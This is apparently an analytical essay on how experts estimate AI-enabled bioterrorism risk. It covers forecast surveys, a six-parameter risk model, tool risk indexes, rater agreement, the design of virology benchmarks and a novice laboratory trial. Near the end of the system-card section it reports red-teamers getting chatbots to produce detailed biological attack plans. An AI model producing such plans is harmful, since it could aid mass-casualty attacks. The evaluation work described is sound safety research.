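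In a survey by Parry and colleagues, the median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, but a quarter of participants put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more. These two thresholds differ by a factor of 200, and the median represents neither group's view. If the risk were the same every year, the lower threshold would correspond to about one outbreak in 20,000 years and the higher to about one in 100 years.

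The range narrowed substantially when 65 of the participants answered again three months later, after seeing the results of the trial and each other's forecasts. Parry and colleagues interpret this as greater consensus. Some of the narrowing may be due to learning from the same new evidence, and some may be due to conformity, as can happen whenever people see the group's answers. Nobody can separate the two effects because participants received the trial results and the forecasts together. The organisers could have shown the trial results to everyone but the other forecasts to only half the participants.

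Experts disagreed about biological weapons long before LLMs. In 2015, when the US government was preparing an analysis of the risks of certain research on viruses, Boddie, Watson and colleagues argued in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* that the government first had to establish how likely bioweapons were to threaten national security and how great the risk was that legitimate research would be misused. They published the results of a Delphi survey on these questions in *Science*. After repeated rounds, the experts still disagreed widely about the likelihood of an attack. Surveys about AI may find similar disagreement, because estimating how much a chatbot adds to the risk requires some idea of the risk without it. If two experts' baselines differ by a factor of 100, learning more about chatbots will not resolve their disagreement.

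More modelling does not necessarily resolve disagreement. In a review of earlier work, Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, notes that two analysts, Bunn and Mueller, used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached very different conclusions. He also cites the 2005 Lugar survey, in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%.

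### Breaking the risk into six parameters

A commenter on the forum post about expert surveys would prefer to ask virologists specific questions, such as whether beginners could carry out key laboratory techniques, instead of how much they fear a pandemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) takes this approach further by dividing one kind of attack into stages, estimating each separately and multiplying the results. It covers only attacks that start an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths and are carried out by "lone wolves", defined as individuals or groups of up to five people who are not acting for a state or terrorist organisation.

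The model has six parameters:

1. how many people there are in each of three groups: biologists with laboratory doctorates, science and engineering graduates, and everyone else;
2. what share of each group could make a virus in a laboratory;
3. what share the authorities or other safeguards would still stop;
4. what share would try in a given year;
5. how often an attack would grow into an epidemic;
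6. how many people an epidemic would kill.

Multiplying the first five parameters gives the yearly probability of an epidemic, and the sixth converts this into expected deaths. Righetti based the estimates on case studies of past bioterrorism, comparable events in other fields, data from a forecasting survey, and interviews with experts on biology and biosecurity. The interviews also influenced the structure of the calculation. Many interviewees said that no single difficult step currently prevents all attacks. They compared the obstacles to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but several together block most routes. Removing two obstacles can therefore increase the risk by more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone, and multiplying the parameters reproduces this effect.

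Righetti puts the current risk at 0.15% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. In the main AI scenario, a trial finds that AI has enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and AI also gives useful help with planning an attack. Righetti estimates the risk in that scenario at 1.0%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%, without further safeguards. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

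Some of the inputs have much better evidence behind them than others. Official statistics can show roughly how many people have science degrees, and researchers can measure what share of novices complete a laboratory task. The estimated share of people who would try to cause an epidemic is less than one in a million and is based on very few historical cases. In the AI scenario, Righetti doubles this share for graduates and for the general public, presumably because more people would attempt an attack that looks achievable, but no trial can test that assumption.

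#### How uncertainty grows

Multiplying uncertain estimates produces a result that is more uncertain than any of them. For example, a hypothetical model multiplies six parameters to get a central estimate of 0.1% a year, and each parameter has a 90% range from a third of its central value to three times that value. If all six were at the top of their ranges, the result would be 3⁶ = 729 times the central estimate, or about 73% a year. This is very unlikely if the errors are independent, because some estimates will be too high and others too low.

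Analysts usually deal with this through Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each parameter from its range, multiplies the six values and repeats this thousands of times. Analysts often assume that such quantities follow a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale. If the parameters in the invented model do, the combined 90% range runs from 0.007% to 1.5%, a factor of about 15 on either side of the central estimate. The upper end is more than 200 times the lower end, although the upper end of each parameter's range is no more than nine times its lower end.

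The simulated range is this narrow only because the simulation assumes that the errors in each estimate are independent. An expert who overestimates how easily people learn laboratory work may also overestimate how many would try and how many would evade detection. The errors would then add up instead of cancelling, and the true range would lie between the simulated range and the extreme case.

Righetti's ranges are also wide: the upper end of the baseline estimate is 70 times the lower end. The sixth parameter contributes a lot to the uncertainty about deaths, because Righetti thinks an epidemic might kill between 100,000 and 10 million people. The range for how often an attack would become an epidemic is only 10% to 40%, which looks narrow for something with so few precedents. A reader who doubts that range can enter a different value in the online version of the model and see how the results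 change. If the model gave only a single figure of 0.3%, it would be hard to tell which assumption to dispute.

Righetti's figure of 2,000 expected deaths a year is the median result of the simulation, with a 90% range from 146 to 35,000. The mean must be larger, because the high results are so far above the median. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, the mean is about four times the median, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year. A government comparing this risk with road accidents or influenza would normally want the mean.

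#### What the reviewers thought

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's analysis and gave their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower, at 0.1% a year at present and 0.6% in the AI scenario, with expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000. Righetti takes this as broad agreement, but the analysis probably influenced the reviewers' estimates. Collecting their estimates before they saw any of Righetti's would have been a stricter test.

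Even the small differences could affect a decision. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths in the AI scenario at about $100 billion, which meets the definition of "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety framework. The reviewers' medians imply about 6,000 extra deaths, or about $50 billion by the same valuation, which is below the threshold.

The published estimates look quite similar when set side by side, but they refer to different events.

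| Source | Event | Median without assumptions | Median if AI helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, July 2025 | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% (LLMs match the best virology team) |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% (five times as many novices succeed with LLMs) |
| Righetti | Lone-wolf epidemic with over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.0% (help with laboratory work and planning) |
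| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Parry and colleagues included accidents. Righetti left out accidents and attacks by states and larger groups, but counted much smaller epidemics. These differences push the estimates in opposite directions, so the similar figures may be partly a coincidence. The AI scenarios are even less alike. One involves answers to written questions, and another involves a measured improvement in novices' laboratory work. Experts who think tacit knowledge is the main obstacle would react very differently to these two scenarios.

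The estimates are not independent either. FRI helped run the survey in Righetti's report, and Bridget Williams, who co-wrote the post by Parry and colleagues, worked on that survey. The field is small, so some specialists may have answered more than one of these surveys. If they share a mistaken idea of how often somebody would attempt an attack, that error will appear in all four rows of the table.

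## Experts as raters of biological tools and AI models

Expert raters judge something that already exists, such as a protein design program or a chatbot's answer to a virology question. They can read the program's documentation or compare the answer with their own experience, so they have more evidence than the experts in probability surveys, who estimate the chance of events that may never happen. But raters still have to decide how much a capability matters, and competent specialists can disagree about that.

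### The Global Risk Index

Developers usually test LLMs by asking them questions or by red-teaming, which means trying to get harmful or unwanted results from a model. Red-teaming suits biological AI tools less well. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that using a tool to design a new virus and then testing how harmful the virus is would probably be too dangerous and expensive. GovAI suggested that governments start by regularly searching the literature for evidence of dangerous capabilities. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, also favoured assessments that draw on publications and conversations with stakeholders. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues reported in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that no third party had by then published a biosecurity assessment of an AI model trained on biological sequences or structures.

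RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published the Global Risk Index in 2025 to assess many tools at once. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes how the team worked:

1. They defined eight categories: protein engineering, small biomolecule design, genome design, viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into cells, for example in gene therapy), vaccines and the immune system, pathogen properties, interactions between pathogens and hosts, and the design and automation of experiments.
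2. They found 1,131 tools. A literature search produced 890, experts suggested 196 and a targeted search added 45.
3. They shortlisted 367 tools that might have frontier capabilities, meaning capabilities among the most advanced in the field.
4. From these they chose 57 finalists, aiming for variety in the tasks, the types of model and the capabilities that somebody could misuse.
5. They assessed each finalist's misuse-relevant capabilities, as well as its maturity and availability.
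6. They combined these assessments into a composite score.

The total counts each tool only once, so the literature search presumably missed the 196 tools that experts suggested, about one in six of the total. This is a good reason to ask experts even when a project relies mainly on published papers.

Thirteen of the 57 tools in the final set were rated red (high concern) and 15 amber (follow up case by case). The other 29 required no immediate action. The team intended the scores to show which tools deserve closer study, and Zakaria recommends urgent evaluations and red-teaming for the priority tools. A red score is therefore a reason for experts to examine a tool soon, not evidence that anyone has used it to cause harm or shown that they could.

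Zakaria's phrase "nearly 1 in 4" is also easy to misread, because it describes only the 57 tools that the team picked for being advanced and different from each other. The share of red tools is probably much lower among all 1,131, and it could also differ among the 367 on the shortlist, because the team did not pick the finalists at random.

Judgements of misuse-relevant capabilities concern what somebody could do with a tool, while judgements of maturity and availability concern how well developed it is and who can get it. Over 60% of the 13 red tools, or at least eight, are open source. Zakaria points out that nobody can recall a tool after an open release, so a government has fewer options left for these tools.

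Zakaria's slides do not give the formula for the composite score, but the choice of formula can change which tools rank highest. Suppose raters use a scale from 1 to 5. Tool A has a very worrying capability, but only its developer can use it, so it gets 5 for capability and 1 for availability. Tool B gets 3 for both. Adding the scores gives each tool 6, while multiplying them gives Tool A 5 and Tool B 9.

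| Rule for combining | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 6 | 6 |
| Multiply them | 5 | 9 |
| Take the higher one | 5 | 3 |

Multiplying makes sense if the aim is to find tools that people could misuse today. A government that worries about theft or leaks might prefer the last rule, since tool A would immediately become much more dangerous if somebody stole it.

The Index team rated capabilities, as Pannu and colleagues recommend. Regulators have often relied instead on lists of pathogens, which are easy to follow but do not cover anything new. However, raters who work from publications depend on what developers have tried and chosen to report, so they could have missed Evo's ability to design bacterial viruses until Hie's team demonstrated it. Raters can also overrate a tool that works poorly outside the original laboratory if they believe its developer's optimistic claims.

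Zakaria acknowledges that the risk changes when someone connects a biological tool to general-purpose AI, and that fixed categories miss risks at their boundaries. A tool that only a specialist could operate in 2025 might deserve a higher score once a coding agent can run it for anyone.

The published Index does not name the finalists. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a paper from a three-day hackathon, Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a deliberate precaution against an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if published. An attacker could use a list of red tools to decide where to start. Without the names, Manlangit and colleagues had to compile a substitute list from a public database to study how governments regulate protein engineering tools, the category with the most calls for immediate action.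 The database had no entry for ProteinMPNN, a protein design program they consider influential, so their list omitted it.

Outsiders also cannot check a score without knowing which tool it belongs to. The team could reduce this problem by publishing the complete assessments of a few tools rated green. Readers could then see how the raters applied the scale without learning anything about the tools rated red.

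### A continuous index and a second scoring tool

Most of the 57 finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so a single assessment soon becomes outdated. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a successor that RAND is developing to keep the ratings current. The public will see summaries and charts on a website, and trusted government users will get detailed assessments.

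RAND eventually wants software to search the web for new tools in near-real time. A specialised language model would then read the technical descriptions, make a preliminary assessment of the risk and help decide which tools human experts should review first. This would save the experts a lot of reading, but the software could miss concerning tools. If 20 such tools appear in a year and the software recognises 90% of them, two may never reach an expert, and nobody will notice. RAND could estimate how often this happens by sending the experts a random sample of the tools that the software ranked low.

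Developers will also get an online calculator. They will enter a model's characteristics and their release plans, and it will give them a risk estimate and suggest voluntary safeguards. RAND says the result will not serve as a safety certificate. That is sensible, because a developer who wants to release a model has a reason to choose the more reassuring answer whenever a question is ambiguous. Experts could measure this effect by scoring some of the same models without seeing the developers' answers.

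In February 2026 RAND also published a method for scoring the risk of using AI to modify certain capabilities of viruses. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (2026), a short summary of the RAND report, the method measures both how severe a modification would be and how much technical capability a person would need to make it. The score of the same modification can rise as AI gives more help to people with less skill, so raters would have to repeat the exercise when new models appear.

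RAND proposes the method as a basis for regulatory red lines and conditions on federal funding. These uses require more reliable ratings than deciding what to study next, since a small difference between two raters could determine whether a laboratory gets its grant. ThinkTankWeekly's summary does not mention any test of the scale by independent experts. A basic validation would have several experts separately score the same cases, including some historical ones whose difficulty is now known. If their scores differed widely, or if they rated an easy case as difficult, RAND would need to revise the scale before anyone wrote it into a funding rule.

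### Would two raters give the same score?

The simplest way to compare two raters is to count how often they agree, but this can make poor agreement look excellent. Suppose two experts each look at 100 tools and flag the ones they consider dangerous.

| | Expert B flags the tool | Expert B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A flags the tool | 1 | 4 |
| Expert A does not | 4 | 91 |

The two raters agree on 92 of the 100 tools, mostly because both rarely flag anything. Each flagged five tools, and they had only one of those in common.

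A kappa statistic corrects for this by asking how much better the raters did than chance. For two raters it is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If each expert flagged 5% of the tools at random, they would agree on 90.5% of tools by chance, since both would flag a given tool with probability 0.05 × 0.05 and both would pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.95. Their observed agreement is 92%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these two experts agree about which tools are dangerous only slightly more often than chance would predict.

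The correction is smaller when the ratings are spread more evenly. Two raters who assigned colours at random in the Index's proportions (23% red, 26% amber and 51% green) would agree on about 38% of the tools. If real raters agreed on 75%, kappa would be about 0.6. Weighted kappa is better for colours because it treats a disagreement between red and green as more serious than one between red and amber.

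Neither Zakaria's slides nor ThinkTankWeekly's summary gives a kappa or any other measure of agreement, and RAND doesn't mention one in its description of the Observatory. Zakaria also doesn't say how many people scored each tool. Readers can't tell whether a second team would have put the same 13 tools in the red group. RAND could easily fix this without creating an information hazard by having another team score the 57 tools in confidence and publishing only the kappa.

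A high kappa would not mean that the ratings were right, because two raters who trained in the same laboratory and read the same papers may agree because of a shared misconception. A low kappa is more conclusive, since at least one of two contradictory ratings of a tool must be wrong.

### How virologists wrote a test for AI models

Experts who assess LLMs often do most of their work before the model answers anything, by writing questions and deciding which answers are correct. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test this way, with support from the Frontier Model Forum. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, explain that many of its troubleshooting questions include images or call for tacit knowledge. The question writers wanted questions that mattered in practice and that nobody could answer by searching the internet. They left out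 explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how several AI models performed on the text-only part of the test.

Virologists both wrote and reviewed the questions. Review is particularly important for questions about tacit knowledge, because the author cannot cite a textbook to prove the answer right. A virologist who asks for the most likely cause of a failed experiment may have in mind a mistake that is common in one laboratory but rare elsewhere. A reviewer who works out an answer before seeing the author's is more likely to notice this than one who reads the author's answer first and finds it plausible.

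Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test substantially more informative about real-world risk than two other tests that developers often use. In one part of LAB-Bench, a general test of biology research skills, models must find artificial errors inserted into published protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that these resemble the errors people make in practice. They also find that many questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, look like a science quiz.

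To interpret a model's score, readers need a human baseline, meaning the score people get under stated conditions. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise. This comparison favors the experts in one respect, because a model has to answer questions from every area. Matching questions to expertise also meant that each expert answered a different set. If one area had harder questions than the others, the average would depend on how many of its specialists took part.

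The same problem affects a newer test about human pathogens. Every model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* beat the experts on this test, with scores from 48.3% to 61%, but each expert again answered only questions matched to them, while the models answered the complete set. Developers create another mismatch if they give a model only the text questions in the virology test and compare its score with that of experts who also had to interpret images. The fairest comparison would give the model only the questions that a particular expert answered, with the same material.

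The specialists' baseline of 22.1% in their own field may be low simply because the questions are very hard, as SecureBio intended. But Donoughe, who led SecureBio's AI group, mentions another possibility in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*. Donoughe says the group's research has found that scientists overestimate how much they agree with each other, even on topics that seem uncontroversial. Some of the "wrong" answers may therefore come from virologists who disagreed with the question writer for good reasons. An LLM that has learned from thousands of papers might then beat them partly by guessing what a typical virologist would write. SecureBio could investigate this by showing the disputed questions to a third group of specialists, without telling them which answer came from the question writer and which from the test-taker.

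### Outside experts in system cards

When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. Companies also define capability thresholds, such as being able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and promise stronger protections for models that cross them. No test score alone can show that a model has crossed such a threshold, so the company and its advisers must judge whether it has.

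NTI compared two of these judgements from April 2026, Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5.5. The companies placed their models in equivalent risk tiers. Both concluded that their model could meaningfully help users with some technical background, but that its help would not equal an expert's in developing new weapons capable of catastrophe. SecureBio said it was uncertain how well GPT-5.5's biological safeguards would withstand attempts to get around them. Anthropic described the risk of a biological catastrophe, with its own protections in place, as "very low but not negligible".

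Including an outside organisation's doubts in a system card is useful, because the company could easily have left them out. But NTI's account gives no number for either SecureBio's "uncertainty" or Anthropic's "very low", so readers may disagree about what these terms mean as widely as Morgan's science advisers disagreed about "likely". The companies could ask each outside expert for a probability and publish the range.

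The outside experts are not fully independent either. Ben Mueller of SecureBio writes, in the same post as Donoughe, that all the frontier AI companies and all the major government AI agencies work with SecureBio's AI team. When companies use the same tests, their models are easier to compare, but a mistake in one test could affect several companies' decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, which supported the virology test, is also an association of the companies whose models SecureBio examines.

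#### Epoch AI's criticism

In a June 2025 article for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg examined what eight AI companies had published about biological risk. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Readers can interpret these results because the questions, or at least examples, are usually public. For most of the other tests, which include trials with people, Ho and Berg could do little more than trust the companies. As far as Ho and Berg knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about whether they had tested their models for biological risk.

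Their main example is a trial for Claude Opus 4, a model that Anthropic released in May 2025. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model and some with only the internet, and Anthropic compared their scores. Participants with only the internet scored 25%. A fivefold improvement, one of the thresholds for significant additional risk, would have required a score of 125%, but Anthropic did not say in the system card whether scores could exceed 100%. If they could not, no model could have crossed that threshold. Anthropic also did not publish the marking scheme, so readers could not tell what the raters had rewarded.

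Ho and Berg accept that some details could help an attacker, but they don't think this explains every omission, since nobody could misuse the range of possible scores. They also point out that companies have a commercial reason to test or report too little, and suggest that assessments by outsiders such as SecureBio or the UK government's AI Security Institute may deserve more trust. However, these outsiders often cannot use a model before its release.

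Anthropic had already conceded part of this in the system card, where it wrote that it was unsure how the uplift it measured would carry over to the real world and that it was funding longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skills. Despite their criticism, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely right to add stronger protections to Claude Opus 4. The company had said only that it could no longer clearly rule out that the model was dangerous.

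The same experts with the same evidence could support opposite decisions about a model, depending on how the question is worded. If a company asks them whether they can rule out that the model would help an amateur make a weapon, most will say no once it does well on written tests. If the company asks whether anybody has shown that it would, most will also say no, because the necessary trials are slow and rare. Multiple experts told NTI that the field had produced many test results without first deciding how much risk was acceptable, so nobody could say what should follow from a particular score.

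Companies could disclose more about the experts in their system cards without revealing anything hazardous. A company could report how many outside experts it consulted, their fields, exactly what it asked them and how many thought the model had crossed the threshold. Readers could then at least distinguish a unanimous panel of 12 from a single consultant.

In April 2026, scientists who red-team chatbots shared transcripts with the *New York Times*. According to the newsletter *This week in AIxBio (April 30, 2026)*, the transcripts showed that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can produce detailed plans for biological attacks, sometimes with strategic suggestions that nobody had requested. Such transcripts show that a model's safeguards can fail, but they are weaker evidence of uplift. A specialist knows which follow-up questions to ask and can recognise mistakes in the answers, but a novice might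 do neither. A detailed plan may also be wrong, and newspaper readers cannot tell how many attempts the scientists made to get these answers.

### When models outperform their examiners

All these methods assume that the experts know more than the system they are assessing, which is no longer always true. NTI reports that a panel of specialists could not solve some of the problems on BioMysteryBench, a new Anthropic test of bioinformatics (the analysis of biological data by computer), and that Claude Mythos Preview solved 30% of those problems. This figure doesn't measure how often the model failed on problems that the specialists found manageable.

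The result is impressive but probably somewhat overstates the model's advantage over specialists. The panel's score on these problems is zero by definition, because these are the ones it failed to solve. A second panel of equally good specialists would probably have solved some of them. For example, a test might have 100 problems, of which any good panel solves 60, no panel solves 20, and each panel has an even chance of solving each of the remaining 20. The first panel would fail on about 30 problems, and the second would solve about five of those, or 17%. The model's 30% should then be compared with 17% instead of zero. Anthropic could measure this effect by giving the unsolved problems to a new panel.

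Somebody also had to know the right answers to problems that the panel could not solve. This is possible when the answer does not depend on the examiners' expertise. For instance, a scientist who has switched off one gene in a yeast sample can ask others to identify it from the resulting data, and will know the answer even if no specialist could work it out.

Donoughe would like to see many more tests of this kind. Most existing tests divide expert knowledge into small questions, so once models outperform the best scientists, nobody can write hard enough questions or reliably mark the answers. SecureBio has tried to make a harder test with World Class Biology, a set of problems on which experts score under 15%, but better models will eventually outgrow it too. Donoughe proposes setting tasks that experts cannot do themselves but can check afterwards. For example, an expert may be able to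 verify a mathematical proof they could not have discovered, and in biology an experiment can show whether a prediction was right.

An enzyme laboratory could run such a test with 100 variants that nobody has measured yet. Experts and AI models would each predict which variants will outperform the original enzyme, and the organisers would keep the predictions sealed until the laboratory had the results. Everyone would face the same questions, unlike in the virology baseline, and measurements rather than expert opinion would determine who was right. The experiments would need to be new, because published results might be in a model's training data.

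SecureBio has already used a laboratory result to support one of its tests, ABC-Bench, which measures whether AI agents can carry out technical steps in molecular biology. Biologists with doctorates averaged 24% on the test, and leading models matched or beat them. SecureBio then had a laboratory robot follow a protocol that an AI system had written, and DNA sequencing confirmed that the robot had assembled the DNA. This is better evidence than an expert's opinion that the protocol looked right. However, one success does not show how often such protocols work, and because a robot did the work, it is weak evidence that a novice could have followed the same instructions.

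Donoughe also uses SecureBio's research to argue that tacit knowledge matters less than many people think. Besides overestimating how much they agree, scientists apparently overestimate their own abilities and how hard it is to write down what they know. The post gives no data for these findings, so readers cannot judge how strong they are. The findings may also apply better to planning and interpretation than to hands-on lab work, where LLMs gave novices no significant gain in the bench trial.

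Experiments cannot replace expert judgement everywhere. Donoughe accepts that they are unsuitable for assessing a new theory or research direction, whose value may only become clear years later. Testing a model on its own can be misleading, because scientists increasingly work with AI, and the combination may do better or worse than either alone. Experiments are least available for the most dangerous capabilities, so raters still have to extrapolate from harmless capabilities, even if the model surpasses their knowledge of the subject.

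## How expert predictions compared with test results

Most expert predictions about AI and biology can't be scored yet. Some, such as the National Academies' statement about virus design, had no date or probability, and others concern epidemics in 2028. However, two FRI surveys included questions whose answers are now known. In one, participants expected AI to take years longer than it did to match leading virologists on a written test. In the other, they expected AI to help novices in a laboratory far more than it appears to have.

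### The virology test

For its July 2025 study of AI and epidemic risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants when LLMs would reach each capability in its scenarios. Most did not expect LLMs to match the best team on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. The survey closed in February 2025, and OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April, at least five years earlier than most participants expected.

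A predicted date alone doesn't show how bad a forecast was. Two people whose best guess was 2032 might have given different chances of the event happening in 2025, one 20% and the other 2%. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, distinguishes between them. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the event happened in 2025, the first person would score 0.64 and the second 0.96, while someone who said 50% would score 0.25.

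FRI thinks LLMs probably also perform strongly on long written questions about biological risk, another of the capabilities in the study. Most experts had expected these capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. It is more worrying that two arrived early than if only one had, but they aren't independent evidence of poor forecasting, since the same improvement in LLMs probably caused both.

Many participants had probably not used the best models available at the time, and OpenAI was presumably already testing o3 while some participants were answering. But the superforecasters, who are used to looking up recent trends, also expected a wait of about five years.

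### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a research non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the bench trial with novices mentioned earlier. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, counts the trial as one of the two most rigorous attempts so far to study AI's biological risks empirically.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) recruited 153 people in the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. After everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs, the researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use LLMs as well. The LLM group could choose among the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

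The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and did not let them ask anyone for help. There were five tasks: measuring small amounts of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three, called the "core" tasks, together model part of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was how many participants completed all three.

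Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance, and the scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group. A lower pass mark could only have increased the success rates, so the change doesn't explain why the forecasts were too high.

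Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with anything from LLMs reducing the success rate by three quarters to LLMs multiplying it by 2.6. With two more successes, the LLM group would have had the higher success rate.

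Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task, and Hong and colleagues give the ratios:

| Task | LLMs and internet | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
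| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. The best evidence of a benefit is for growing cells, where the LLM group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with LLMs succeeded at this task, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. However, the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks, and they used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit and need less evidence to call it significant.

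Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people had to pass the early steps to reach the later ones, so an early lead tends to persist. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that LLMs probably helped modestly and that a large effect is unlikely. This seems reasonable, although they decided on the pooled analysis only after the trial.

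Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks. At the success rates they found, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that LLMs did not help at all.

### Scoring the forecasts of the trial

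Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. The table shows the median predictions for each type of forecaster and their absolute errors (the difference between prediction and result, in percentage points). The last column gives the prediction for the LLM group divided by the prediction for the internet group.

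| Forecasters | Internet only | Error | With LLMs | Error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 5.4 | 27% | 21.8 | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8.2% | 1.6 | 16.2% | 11.0 | 1.98 |
| Virologists | 30% | 23.4 | 40% | 34.8 | 1.33 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | | 5.2% | | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who know most about this kind of work, gave medians furthest from the results for both groups of novices, but their predictions implied the smallest relative uplift. Their ratio of 1.33 is the closest to the trial's 0.79 and almost equals the 1.32 from Hong and colleagues' pooled model for the three core tasks.

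All the ratios in the table lie within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial cannot show which group was right about relative uplift, or whether the virologists understood AI best. The difference in percentage points is more informative. The median forecasts imply that LLMs would raise the success rate by 15 points among all forecasters, 10 among the virologists and 8 among the superforecasters. The observed difference was −1.4 points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9. All three predictions are above that interval, and the superforecasters' is the closest to it.

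Chance could explain why the internet-only group did worse than the median forecaster predicted. If the group's true success rate had been 12%, as predicted, 76 people would still have had five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. If the true rate with LLMs had been 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, 77 people would have had four or fewer successes less than 1% of the time, so even the superforecasters were almost certainly too optimistic about the LLM group.

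#### Why the ratios need care

As in the July 2025 survey, a ratio of medians is not a median ratio. Suppose there were only three virologists, who made these predictions:

| Virologist | Internet only | With LLMs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 3.0 |
| B | 30% | 75% | 2.5 |
| C | 40% | 40% | 1.0 |
| Median | 30% | 40% | 2.5 |

The medians in this example are the same as the real virologists', and their ratio is 1.33. But the median virologist in the example expected LLMs to multiply success by 2.5. The real virologists may also have expected a larger relative uplift than the ratio of their group medians suggests.

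The differences between the groups of forecasters were also not statistically significant. The comparison between the virologists and everyone else in their predictions for the LLM group came closest, with a p-value of 0.065. Parry and colleagues used t-tests, which compare means, so the results don't directly test the medians in the table. They also repeatedly resampled the forecasters' answers. In more than 75% of the samples, the superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists.

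None of the 17 virologists ranked among the 15 best forecasters, which is another sign that they really were less accurate. The 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. A random pick of 15 forecasters would leave out every virologist only about 1.5% of the time. But the 12 questions used for the ranking all came from one trial, so a virologist who was too optimistic about novices could lose points for the same mistake several times.

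For this ranking, Parry and colleagues used a score that takes account of forecasters' ranges as well as their medians. A common rule of this type gives each quantile a penalty. The penalty is the distance between the quantile and the result, multiplied by the quantile's probability if the result is higher and by one minus that probability if it is lower. Suppose two people predict the LLM group's success rate, and both give a median of 16%. The first gives a 25th percentile of 10% and a 75th percentile of 25%, while the second gives 4% and 30%. With a result of 5.2%, their penalties are:

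- first forecaster: 0.75 × 4.8 + 0.5 × 10.8 + 0.25 × 19.8 = 13.95
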